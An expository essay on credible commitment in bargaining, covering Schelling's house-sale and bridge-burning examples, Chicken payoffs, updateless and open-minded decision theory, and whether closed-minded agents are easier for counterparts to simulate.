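# Credible commitment and simulable policies in bargaining between agents

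## What makes a commitment work in bargaining?

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices before its counterpart acts. An agent that cannot back down sometimes gets more than one that can, because its counterpart realises that it will have to give way instead.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) suggests that some agents may be better than others at making credible commitments because their plans are easier to check. It compares a closed-minded agent, which keeps to its original plan whatever new possibilities occur to it, with an open-minded agent, which reconsiders its plan when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. Other agents may find the closed-minded agent easier to simulate, that is, to predict by running or analysing the rule it follows. If so, its commitments are more effective.

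This is a conjecture, stated in a single sentence in a list of future work. It illustrates one of three reasons an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded. The other two are that open-mindedness may require more computation, and that the agent may fear coming to hold beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. The paper contains no model or proof of the conjecture, though it mentions a possible follow-up. According to the paper, a rigorous treatment would need further machinery to describe what an agent believes about its own future beliefs. But the conjecture relies on a much older idea in game theory, that a commitment helps only if the counterpart finds out about it in time.

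### Policies and first moves

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation. "Swerve" is an action, while "swerve if the other driver keeps coming, otherwise drive on" is a policy. The best response to a policy is the action that does best against it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proposed equilibrium in 1951 as a general way of solving games. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John von Neumann had by then reduced games that unfold over time to a single stage at which all players choose their strategies simultaneously. Players in such a game can't see each other's choices, so none can influence another by choosing early.

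When one player chooses first and the others observe the choice, economists call that player a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each of her options, then picks the one that gives her the best outcome once the follower has responded. That option might be a poor choice if the follower's action were already fixed.

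An agent can lead by choosing its policy first and still be the last to act. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treats the power to commit oneself to an action as equivalent to having the first move. He describes a threat, by contrast, as a commitment to a way of reacting, made before the other player moves.

### Binding oneself and being seen to

The economist Thomas Schelling had set out the basic logic a few years earlier. He thought of it as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself, as he noted in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993). His best example, from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), concerns the sale of a house.

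A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more won't persuade the seller, who knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any price above $16,000, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he does better to walk away. A seller who knows all this can take $16,000 or keep the house.

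Calling the buyer's position credible implies both that he will refuse to pay more and that the seller knows this before naming a final price. The bet guarantees only the refusal. Suppose the buyer never shows the seller the contract, and the seller, who takes him for an ordinary buyer, holds out for $18,000. Before making the bet, the buyer would have accepted and come out $2,000 ahead. Now he has to refuse, and there is no sale. Schelling calls such a device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

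His military example works the same way. An army that burns the bridges behind it may dishearten the enemy and induce it to withdraw, since the enemy now faces troops who cannot retreat. If the enemy never notices the fire, it won't change its plans, and the army will have lost its way out without gaining anything.

A commitment can also fail because it does not hold, even if everybody knows about it. Suppose the seller learns of the bet and offers the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If the third party accepts, the buyer has to bargain like anyone else. Vague commitments have a similar weakness. If someone leaves himself discretion in carrying out a threat, the other side has grounds to expect that he will use it to back out. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little discretion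 as possible. This is an argument for rigid policies, but it concerns the temptation to back out, whereas Macé and colleagues had in mind how hard a policy is to read.

A commitment must also reach the other party in time to affect what they do. Suppose two people bargain by letter in a culture where a signed offer binds absolutely. Each offer takes effect on signature, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, and their prices are incompatible, neither can back down and no sale takes place.

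### Alice and her counterpart

Macé and colleagues illustrate their ideas with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. In their version, the counterpart moves first, and Alice sees that move before making her own. But Alice has chosen her policy beforehand, and the counterpart can work out what it is before moving. In a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues describe the counterpart as able to "fully simulate" her policy.

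Alice has two possible observations and two possible actions, so she has four possible policies. Two of them can be set aside because they have her swerve after the counterpart has swerved, which gives up a win. Of the other two, the firm policy is to dare whatever the counterpart does, and the yielding policy is to dare only if the counterpart has swerved. The payoffs are as follows, with the counterpart's first and Alice's second.

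| | Alice is firm | Alice is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart dares | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Counterpart swerves | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

Alice's payoffs come from Macé and colleagues. The counterpart's payoffs mirror hers, so both agents prefer winning to giving way and strongly prefer giving way to a crash, as the paper's argument requires.

If a counterpart knows that Alice is firm, it expects −10 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves and Alice gets 0. If it knows that she is yielding, it expects 0 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it dares, and Alice swerves and gets −1. As a leader, Alice would therefore choose the firm policy, which gives her one unit more than yielding.

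With the counterpart's action held fixed, the firm policy never does better than the yielding one. If the counterpart swerves, Alice gets 0 under either policy. If it dares, she gets −10 under the firm policy and −1 under the yielding one. Firmness can therefore help her only by changing what the counterpart does. If she commits to it in secret, she cannot gain from it, and she does nine units worse than if she had yielded when the counterpart happens to dare.

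The counterpart's expectations can, to some extent, substitute for observing Alice's choice. If neither side sees the other's choice, the game has one equilibrium in which Alice is firm and the counterpart swerves, and another in which Alice yields and the counterpart dares. Which one the players reach depends on what the counterpart expects. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to Alice's being firm. Daring then brings it −10*q* on average and swerving brings −1, so it swerves whenever *q* is above one in ten. A crash is so bad that a commitment can work without the counterpart being anywhere near certain of it. But the counterpart's suspicion helps a yielding Alice as much as a firm one, since both get 0 when it swerves. For firmness to bring Alice more than yielding would, the counterpart needs some evidence that distinguishes the two.

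Alice still needs a reason to carry out her commitment. Once the counterpart has dared, she can swerve for −1 or crash for −10, and any ordinary reasoner would swerve. Schelling represents a commitment as a player's visible and irreversible reduction of some of her own payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, a fine on swerving makes Alice prefer the crash only if it exceeds 9. If the fine were 5, she would still swerve, and a counterpart who knew about the fine would still dare, leaving her with −6, which is worse than she would have done with no commitment.

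Macé and colleagues assume an updateless agent, which carries out the policy that looked best at the outset even after seeing the counterpart's move, so they don't need a fine to make it keep its commitment. They also distinguish a normal counterpart, which responds as well as it can to the policy it expects, from a crazy one, which dares whatever Alice's policy is. Firmness fails against a crazy counterpart even when Alice is really committed and the counterpart knows it.

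### Finding out what Alice will do

Alice can't convince a normal counterpart that she is committed just by saying so, because an Alice who would yield wants the counterpart to swerve just as much as a firm one does, and can say the same words. Schelling argues that communicating a commitment means communicating evidence that it exists. For example, a man can show that he has a loaded gun, but he cannot prove it by saying so. Schelling notes that democracies exploit this through the mandatory secret ballot. Because a voter cannot prove how she voted, she cannot sell her vote, and nobody gains by threatening her over it.

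The counterpart could also look at Alice's track record. Suppose she has played fifty games, and in each one her opponent swerved and she dared. A firm player and a yielding player would both have this record, because both dare when the opponent swerves. They differ only in what they do when the opponent dares, and a commitment that works keeps that situation from arising. One past crash would be far more informative than the fifty wins, but it would have hurt the players involved.

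Reputation can still give Alice a reason to be firm. A union with many negotiations ahead loses more by conceding than the concession itself, because the next employer will hear about it. As Schelling points out, this requires both the opening demand and the final settlement to become public.

Simulation avoids these difficulties because the counterpart can run Alice's policy with "the counterpart dares" as the input. The firm policy returns "dare", and the yielding policy returns "swerve". The counterpart learns how Alice would respond to daring before it makes a move, without relying on her word or causing a crash, and can choose its own move accordingly. If the policy is simple enough, reading it may be sufficient.

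Between people, the nearest equivalent to simulation is inspecting whatever binds the other side. The seller can read the betting contract, for example. In another of Schelling's cases, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and the seller sees the agent's instructions. Such inspection shows that a particular option is unavailable to the other side. A full simulation would cover everything the agent might do, including its reactions to events that the people who wrote its instructions never considered. Simulation also requires access to the policy and some effort, and it is only as good as the match between the policy examined and the one the agent later follows.

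The model of Macé and colleagues has none of these limits. Their normal counterpart predicts Alice's entire policy perfectly and without effort, including what she will do after becoming aware of something new. Such a counterpart can read an open-minded policy as easily as a closed-minded one, so the conjecture can only be true of counterparts for whom simulation takes effort or sometimes fails.

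## What separates a closed-minded commitment from an open-minded one?

Alice is updateless, so whatever she observes, she follows the policy that had the highest expected payoff from some early standpoint, which Macé and colleagues call time 0. She calculates that payoff with her prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence.

Closed-minded and open-minded agents are both updateless in this sense, but they differ in what they do when they think of a possibility their prior left out.

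### Why a predictable agent might want to be updateless

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives a standard example. You are dying of thirst in the desert, with no money on you, when a near-perfect predictor finds you. He will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you get there, and he cannot make you pay. Once you reach the cash machine, you gain nothing by paying him.

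An agent that always does what is best from its current position would keep the $1,000 once it had been rescued. The rescuer predicts this and leaves it in the desert. An updateless agent compares the two policies from the standpoint it had before the rescue, and sees that it will live if it is going to pay and die if it is not. It would pay, so the rescuer gives it a lift. Paying is the better policy only because the rescue depends on the prediction. If the rescuer picked up everyone he met, paying would cost $1,000 and bring no benefit, so an updateless agent would not adopt that policy.

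Updateless agents can still learn. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this learning as reacting to new information the way the agent's past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and adds that the agent has to decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond well to more situations, but other agents can sometimes exploit that dependence. Soto thinks no single rule works for every agent, because the best choice depends on the agent's prior.

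In Chicken, Alice can choose a yielding policy, under which her action depends on what her counterpart has done, or a firm policy, under which it doesn't. Which is better depends on whom she expects to meet.

### When some counterparts are crazy

If every counterpart is normal, Alice should be firm. Now suppose she knows some counterparts are crazy and will dare regardless. Let *p* be her prior probability of facing one.

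If she is firm, a normal counterpart swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one dares and she gets −10. Her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she yields, both kinds of counterpart dare, she swerves, and she gets −1 every time. Firmness is therefore better only if *p* is below 1/10. (The same fraction came up earlier as a threshold for the counterpart's belief that Alice is firm. It recurs because the two players' payoffs mirror each other.)

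If *p* = 0.05, a firm Alice wins ninety-five of a hundred encounters without losing anything and crashes in the other five, for a total of −50. An Alice who always yields ends up with −100.

The five crashes are hard to accept when they come. Normal counterparts never dare against a firm Alice, so when a counterpart dares, she can infer that it is crazy and that driving on means a certain crash. An agent that acted on this inference would swerve, but normal counterparts would foresee that and dare too, so all hundred counterparts would dare. An updateless Alice accepts the five crashes because the same policy wins the other ninety-five games.

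Macé and colleagues call a counterpart "crazy" if it dares by mistake or because it wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. They also include a perfectly rational counterpart whose preferences make daring its best action whatever Alice does. They concede that crazy counterparts may be quite unlikely in this game, but find it more plausible that a bargaining counterpart has committed itself based on some notion of fairness that the agent has never considered.

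### Thinking of something new

So far Alice has known that crazy counterparts might exist. Suppose instead that the idea has never occurred to her. She has no opinion about how likely they are and takes it for granted that every counterpart is normal. This makes her certain that the firm policy will bring her 0, so she adopts it. Then the counterpart dares, and she realizes that some counterparts might dare no matter what.

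Ordinary Bayesian updating can't describe this change of mind. An agent updates on evidence by ruling out the possibilities in its prior that the evidence contradicts, then rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. This only moves probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind. If Alice was certain that her counterpart was normal, updating can't give any probability to a hypothesis that was missing from her prior. She also assigned zero probability to a counterpart daring against her firm policy, so the usual formula is undefined if one does, because it would require dividing by zero.

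Alice needs a new prior that covers the new possibility. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the relative weights of the old possibilities fixed. If Alice had considered one explanation twice as likely as another, she should still do so after thinking of a third. Macé and colleagues report two limits to the proposal. Thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to reassess the relative weights of the old ones, and the rule doesn't directly constrain how much weight the new one should get. Whether Alice swerves depends on that weight.

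Philosophers disagree about how an agent's beliefs should change when it becomes aware of new possibilities. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) takes several arguments that all support the same rule for responding to evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they support different rules, some apparently too weak and others too strong. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. She argues against critics who say it would have to rely on a defective catch-all proposition, roughly "something I haven't thought of".

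Macé and colleagues give their agent what they call open-minded priors. Whenever its awareness grows, the agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. They treat the rule for working out that prior as an input to their model and don't choose one. As a deliberately unrealistic example, they suppose that Alice spreads her probability evenly over the types of counterpart she can think of, so normal and crazy get one half each. She might more sensibly consider which evolutionary processes could have shaped her counterparts and which bargaining strategies those processes tend to produce.

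When an open-minded Alice sees her counterpart dare, she realizes that crazy counterparts are possible, but she still doesn't treat the daring as evidence that she has met one. She asks how likely a crazy counterpart would have seemed at the outset, and which policy would have been best given that probability. If she puts it at one half, firmness was worth −5 and yielding −1, so she swerves. If she puts it at 3 percent, firmness was worth −0.3, so she dares and crashes, even if everything about the situation now points to a crazy counterpart. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve in both cases.

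A closed-minded Alice would dare in both cases, as if the new hypothesis had never occurred to her. The advantage is that her later choices never depart from her plan. But the plan does badly if her original prior left out something important, and it gives her no instructions if she discovers a rule that makes the planned action impossible. She then has to improvise, perhaps by following the nearest workable policy or by being open-minded just this once. A closed-minded agent need not be tough. If it binds itself to a generous concession before thinking of a better policy, it will keep making the concession after the better policy occurs to it.

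### How a normal counterpart can exploit an open mind

A perfect predictor of Alice has to know how she will behave given what she has seen and thought of by then. The model of Macé and colleagues allows three situations: she sees the counterpart swerve and is unaware that crazy counterparts exist, she sees it dare and is still unaware of this, or she sees it dare and realises that it could be crazy. They assume that a dare always makes her realise this, so the second situation occurs only in the game as she first pictures it. They also assume that the counterpart is aware of everything from the start.

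Alice dares in the first two situations whether she is closed-minded or open-minded. In the third, the closed-minded Alice dares again. A normal counterpart predicts this and swerves, so she wins without ever considering crazy counterparts.

Now suppose Alice is open-minded and would put the prior probability of a crazy counterpart above 1/10 if she thought of one. The normal counterpart predicts this too, so it dares. Alice sees the dare, thinks of crazy counterparts for the first time, revises her prior and swerves. The counterpart gets 0 instead of −1, and Alice gets −1 instead of 0. Both kinds of counterpart dare against the policy she now follows, so she can't tell from the dare which one she has met.

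Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if some adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policies the agent then considers optimal do worse against that adversary than its earlier ones would have. They make both comparisons using the agent's new, wider view of the game.

They then define two ways of being open-minded. Each time its awareness grows, an *ex-ante optimal* agent switches to the policy that now looks best from the standpoint of time 0, among those consistent with what it has already done. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless revising its policy would let an adversary exploit it, in which case it sticks to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

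In Chicken, no policy can satisfy both requirements when the revised probability that the counterpart is crazy is above 1/10. The only unexploitable policy is to dare throughout, and Alice no longer thinks that policy was the best one to adopt. Swerving after a dare leaves her one unit worse off if the counterpart is normal, since it would have swerved if she were committed to daring. It leaves her nine units better off if the counterpart is crazy, because she avoids a crash. At even odds, daring throughout therefore leaves her four units worse off on average than swerving after a dare.

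Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Alice endorses her new prior, and by that prior it is worth losing to some normal counterparts to avoid crashing into crazy ones. Refusing to be exploited would be justified only if exploitation were bad in itself, beyond the payoffs she loses. She also can't count on remaining ignorant of the conflict, since any crazy counterpart she meets will dare and so make her aware of it.

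The argument depends heavily on how Alice builds her new prior. If her principles had implied a prior of 3 percent instead of one half, the ex-ante optimal policy would have matched the closed-minded one, and a normal counterpart would have had nothing to exploit.

### Does the power to revise a commitment give up value?

One reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that in the standard game of Chicken, being able to revoke a commitment loses value. If Alice can back out, her opponent may commit first, leaving her with less than if the opponent had known she couldn't. The result changes only if some opponents are irrational, which the reader considered a very different game. Even then, the reader argued, Alice only needs a probability of meeting such an opponent to decide once whether to commit, and she gains nothing by planning to reconsider.

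Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded agent does not give up expected value in the sense that matters, because it does what would have been best by the prior it believes it should have started with. An agent that knows it hasn't thought of everything can reasonably defer to a later version of itself that has thought of more. They accept that this makes the agent exploitable, with some chance of losing value.

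They also agreed that Alice should assign some probability to all her specific hypotheses being wrong. This might make her more cautious about committing, but it doesn't settle what she should do once a particular hypothesis, such as the crazy counterpart, comes to mind. She can judge her commitment by her earlier, less aware prior or by the one she would now construct, and in some cases the right action depends on which she uses.

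The reader's objection seems strongest when we consider the actual mix of normal and crazy opponents. If only 2 percent of opponents are crazy, but Alice puts the probability at one half when she first thinks of them, she will give way and get −1 in every game. A closed-minded Alice would average −0.2. Giving way is the right choice under the open-minded Alice's revised prior, but it still leaves her worse off on average. If a fifth of opponents are crazy, the closed-minded Alice averages −2, and the open-minded one is right to give way. Thinking of more possibilities therefore helps an agent only if it also assigns them reasonably accurate probabilities.

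Another reader asked what open-mindedness achieves if an adversary can make a threat and wait, knowing that the agent will give in once its awareness grows. Macé and colleagues answered that revising a prior in this way only encourages others to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know at the outset. This gives the agent some protection, but an adversary can still choose which of those things to mention, and has no reason to raise a possibility that would make the agent bargain harder.

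### Why trust the first prior?

Abram Demski supports open-mindedness for a different reason in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. He worries that a strictly updateless agent may never learn from experience in the way we would want.

In one of his examples, a powerful predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 every week, forever. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 in every week for which it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays has a much higher expected value. If the coin then lands tails, a strictly updateless agent keeps paying every week because it still acts on the calculation from before the toss, even though its payments could only have benefited it if the coin had landed heads.

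Strange possibilities in an agent's prior can also lead it to choose a bad policy. Suppose the agent initially gives a 50 percent chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega's offers on Earth, even though no such lizards exist there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, but a broad prior will contain many possibilities like this one.

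Demski argues that people often have good reason to think someone else's beliefs, or their own future beliefs, are more accurate than their current ones, even when they cannot say in detail what those beliefs are. He is responding to the objection that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since that is its most accurate description of the world. An agent that is still finding out which prior it should use should not bind itself permanently to its first attempt. This supports the deference that Macé and colleagues ask of Alice, and it counts against closed-mindedness even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

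But Demski would allow more revision than they do. He suggests that an agent should eventually update on each fact it learns, so that it would at some point stop paying Omega. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original authors says they had two kinds of revision in mind, one prompted by new possibilities and the other by reflection on the principles for setting priors. The result of the coin toss prompts neither, since the agent knew from the beginning that both outcomes were possible. On that account, an open-minded agent would keep paying unless it came to think it should have started with a different prior.

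### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

Macé and colleagues believe an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds. They don't claim that any of these conditions would be enough by itself.

Open-mindedness takes more computation. When an open-minded Alice thinks of something new, she has to construct another prior and work through the game again, possibly with a car coming towards her. If she is closed-minded, she only has to look up what she had already decided.

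Alice may also fear what she will come to believe or want. Open-minded priors are the ones she will later think she should have had, so they are only as good as her later judgement. If she expects somebody to feed her a series of ideas that leads her to conclusions she would now reject, she has a reason to stop listening before that happens.

The remaining condition is that the environment responds differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, all else being equal. Exploitation in Chicken seems to meet this condition, since a normal counterpart dares against an open-minded Alice and swerves against a closed-minded one. Alice can't easily judge beforehand whether this makes being closed-minded worthwhile. At time 0 she may see that an adversary might exploit her changing her mind, but she can't see what she would gain by changing it, because that depends on a possibility she hasn't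 thought of yet.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between responding to new information and being open to exploitation, and that it only explores which partial commitments look best on current beliefs. One participant in the discussion partly agrees but distinguishes two cases. If the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, such as others punishing it for that, and gives the reason enough weight, open-mindedness may itself recommend stopping. If the agent knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded will do more harm than good, so it may as well continue.

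Ease of simulation would be a specific reason of this kind, and Macé and colleagues give it as their example of an environment responding differently. This reason would apply even if open-mindedness never changed what the agent did. An open-minded Alice might, if she thought of crazy counterparts, give them a prior probability of 3 percent and still dare. In Chicken she then does exactly what a closed-minded Alice does, and a perfect predictor swerves for both. A less capable counterpart might easily establish that the closed-minded Alice will dare. To establish the same about the open-minded one, it may have to work out what a dare would make her think of, what prior she would then construct, and which policy she would choose. If it gives up halfway and guesses that she will swerve, it will dare, and they will crash.

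## Is a closed-minded policy really easier to simulate?

Macé and colleagues write only that a closed-minded policy "may be" easier to simulate, and they give no argument for it. A plan that never changes isn't always easier to predict than one that might, though it sounds easier. Some fixed plans are very hard to work out, and some people change their minds in ways that anyone could foresee.

### What the counterpart needs

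To simulate Alice, the counterpart needs her policy or the code that generates it. Records of her past behaviour allow only weaker predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that an agent acts on some model of the world, and derives bounds on how it will behave in environments where nobody has yet observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so better analysis of the same records can't overcome them.

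The counterpart also needs to know what Alice will see and hear. If it runs her policy on the wrong inputs, it finds out what she would do in some other situation. It also needs enough computing power to get an answer before it has to move. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a reasoner can know a program's source code and all the laws of logic without knowing what the program outputs. Finally, the counterpart needs some grasp of the possibilities Alice may come to think of, at least those that could affect what she does.

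With all this, the counterpart can either look inside Alice for a plan she has already made, or run her in a model of the world and watch what she does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares these two methods on AI agents that learn by trial and error. One test environment is Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, where the task is to predict an agent's next five actions or whether it will step on a particular tile during those steps. The researchers conjectured that looking inside the agent would work better unless the simulated world closely matched the real one. Both methods showed benefits in their experiments, but the results were more mixed for predicting events than for predicting actions.

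If the conjecture is right, closed-minded agents have an advantage. A closed-minded Alice has already settled what she will do after a dare, so the counterpart can look it up. An open-minded Alice has no plan for a possibility she hasn't thought of, so the counterpart has to simulate her in a world realistic enough to give her the same ideas she would have in the real one.

### How an open mind adds to the work

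Suppose the counterpart wants to know how Alice will respond if it dares. If she is closed-minded and firm, it looks up "counterpart dares" in her plan and finds that she will dare too.

If Alice is open-minded, the counterpart has to work out what the dare will make her think of. In the model of Macé and colleagues, she always thinks of crazy counterparts. But they point out that she might think of something else, for example that the counterpart really swerved and her senses deceived her. If she were convinced of this, she would drive on, expecting the road to be clear, whereas she might swerve if she thought of crazy counterparts. The counterpart therefore needs to know which idea she will have or, if she has both, how much weight she will give each.

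Then it has to predict her new prior. That prior depends on principles, which Macé and colleagues allow may also change as she reflects. Two open-minded agents could see the same dare, think of the same explanation, and still end up on opposite sides of the 1/10 threshold.

Finally, the counterpart has to work out which policy Alice will choose given that prior. In Chicken this only means comparing −10*p* with −1, but in a negotiation over many issues, finding the best policy could take a lot of computation. Alice only has to do this for the ideas she actually has, whereas the counterpart has to do it for every idea she might have, unless it can predict which one she will have. Some of her ideas could come from a book or a conversation with a third party, so the counterpart also has to predict much of her surroundings.

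Macé and colleagues assume that the counterpart is aware of everything from the start, but a real counterpart may have overlooked the same things as Alice. This doesn't matter if an idea would come out of Alice's own reasoning, because running her code will produce the idea and the counterpart will see her swerve. But if the idea depends on something the counterpart left out of its simulation, the simulated Alice will never have it, and the prediction may be wrong.

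The counterpart's ignorance can even help Alice. Suppose the counterpart has never heard of crazy counterparts and can't think of anything else that would change her mind. It will expect an open-minded Alice to follow her original plan and dare, so it will swerve, just as it would against a closed-minded Alice. She wins, and neither of them finds out that the prediction was unreliable.

So Alice's open mind only causes trouble if the counterpart realises that she may change course. If it can't work out whether she will, it has to guess, but in Chicken a very rough guess is enough. The counterpart swerves if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she will dare, so a firm Alice who is hard to simulate loses the game only if the counterpart is at least 90 percent sure that she would give way.

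### Fixed plans that are hard to work out

A closed-minded agent's plan can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain for ten rounds, and the seller can choose among ten offers in each round. A closed-minded buyer could have a table with a separate response for each of the ten billion possible sequences of offers. The seller can look up any single entry quickly, but if the table has no pattern, he may have to search most of it to find the sequence that gets him the best price. A buyer whose plan is to accept any price up to $16,000 and refuse everything else is equally closed-minded, but the seller can easily understand her whole policy.

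A short policy can also take a long time to run. Suppose Alice decides to have a chess program play against itself for a day, and to dare if White wins. By the time of the game she knows the result, and nothing she thinks of will change her mind. A counterpart that gets her instructions an hour before the game won't have time to find out what she will do. Someone could also write a simple policy in an unfamiliar programming language, or deliberately obscure it. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as a difficulty for an agent that has to recognise when another program is running the same algorithm as its own.

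An agent that wants others to respond to its commitment has good reason to avoid policies like these. But then the agent is easy to simulate because its policy is simple, not because it is closed-minded. An open-minded Alice could also adopt a simple rule and revise it only on rare occasions that a counterpart can easily recognise.

A closed-minded plan is also easy to simulate only while it applies. If her planned action turns out to be impossible, the counterpart needs to know how she will improvise. She might switch to the "nearest" workable policy, but "nearest" could mean several things. If she is open-minded just this once, the counterpart must again predict her ideas, priors and plans.

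### Open minds that are easy to predict

An open-minded agent still follows a policy, which includes instructions for revising its plans. A counterpart that has the whole policy and is capable enough can run those instructions too.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which an agent's ability to change doesn't prevent prediction. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and is considering whether to blackmail it with a computer virus. The agent can rewrite itself after he takes the copy but before he decides. He knows this, and he can work out from the original code whether the agent would rewrite itself to refuse his demands. If it would, he doesn't release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the researcher predicts perfectly, so the example doesn't show how much work the prediction takes. But it does show that an agent can change its plans, or even its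 code, and remain predictable in principle.

A less capable counterpart may not need to run the whole policy. In Chicken, it only has to know whether Alice's revised probability that her counterpart is crazy will be above or below 10 percent. If it can tell from her principles that she would settle between 2 and 6 percent, it knows that she will dare, and if between 20 and 60 percent, that she will swerve. It needs to do more work only when the range includes 10 percent, such as 5 to 20 percent. It can also ignore any ideas that have no bearing on the game.

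Sometimes the counterpart decides what Alice learns. Predicting which ideas will reach her may be hard for a bystander, but it is much easier for a counterpart that supplies them. If the counterpart has her code, it can test ideas on a simulated Alice until it finds one that makes her swerve, then mention that idea to the real Alice. It doesn't have to know how she would react to all the others.

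In this case the open-minded Alice is easy to simulate, and this doesn't help her. She would be better off if the counterpart couldn't simulate her, since it might then swerve for safety. Becoming closed-minded would help her by making her stay firm, which is a separate advantage from being easier to simulate. She would have this advantage even against a perfect predictor.

Being easy to simulate therefore helps Alice only if she really will dare after a dare. Whether she is closed-minded or open-minded, the counterpart must be able to find out easily that she will dare then. Closed-mindedness often makes this easier, because the counterpart doesn't have to work out what she might think of, but not always. A simple rule with a few foreseeable exceptions could be about as easy to check as a simple rule with none, and much easier than a fixed plan that takes a day to compute. The conjecture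 seems most plausible when the closed-minded and open-minded agents start with equally simple plans, the open-minded one could have many different ideas during the game, and the counterpart can't control or foresee which.

### The tyranny of the weak

Game theorists had shown much earlier that a player can gain from being simple enough for its opponent to figure out. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) consider a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning ability and one that can only use strategies a finite automaton could carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, where each state determines its next move and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

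Gilboa and Samet also require the automaton to be connected, so the opponent can always move it from any state to any other by some sequence of moves. The unlimited player can therefore experiment safely until it has learned how the automaton behaves, steer it into any state, and play the best response from then on. Only long-run average payoffs count, so any payoffs lost while experimenting don't matter. They prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever automaton it faces.

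The limited player can exploit this. It knows that its opponent will learn its machine and respond as well as possible, so it can choose a machine for which the opponent's best response suits the limited player. In repeated Chicken, it could choose a machine with a single state that always dares. The opponent crashes a few times, realises that the machine will always dare, and swerves from then on. Gilboa and Samet call this kind of advantage "blackmail". They subtitled their 1987 working paper "the strength of weakness" and changed the subtitle to "the tyranny of the weak" for publication.

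The result supports part of the conjecture. If the opponent can read a policy and will respond as well as it can, whoever chose the policy has in effect moved first. But the limited player could also have chosen a two-state machine that dares after its opponent swerves and swerves after its opponent dares. This machine is also readable and nearly as easy to learn, but it doesn't win as the firm one does. Once the opponent learns that it gives way, the opponent dares in every round and the limited player gets −1 each time.

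The benefit also depends on the game. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to the payoff the automaton could have guaranteed itself. For example, if two players each show heads or tails, and one wins when the coins match while the other wins when they don't, a machine whose next move the opponent can predict will lose every round. Being predictable helps in Chicken because both drivers want to avoid a crash, so the opponent uses what it learns to get out of the way.

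This model has no new possibilities, so it doesn't directly compare open-minded and closed-minded players. Still, the assumption of connectedness gives the conjecture some unexpected support. If an open-minded Alice thinks of crazy counterparts, no move by her opponent will make her forget them. In automata terms, she can't return to her earlier state, so her policy is not connected. An opponent that experiments to learn how she behaves may therefore change her permanently. This could help the opponent if a dare makes her more cautious, but a dare could also give her the idea of building a reputation for toughness, and the opponent would then regret experimenting. A closed-minded Alice who always dares carries no such risk, but one who planned to punish the first dare forever would be just as dangerous to experiment on.

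### The agent that simulates its predictor

Gary Drescher proposed a related problem, "Agent simulates predictor", in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev posted it on the forum LessWrong a year later as *Example decision theory problem*. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

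In Drescher's version, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent learns from its simulation what is in the closed box, regards the contents as settled, and takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. But the predictor understands that such an agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have treated the prediction as depending on its own choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

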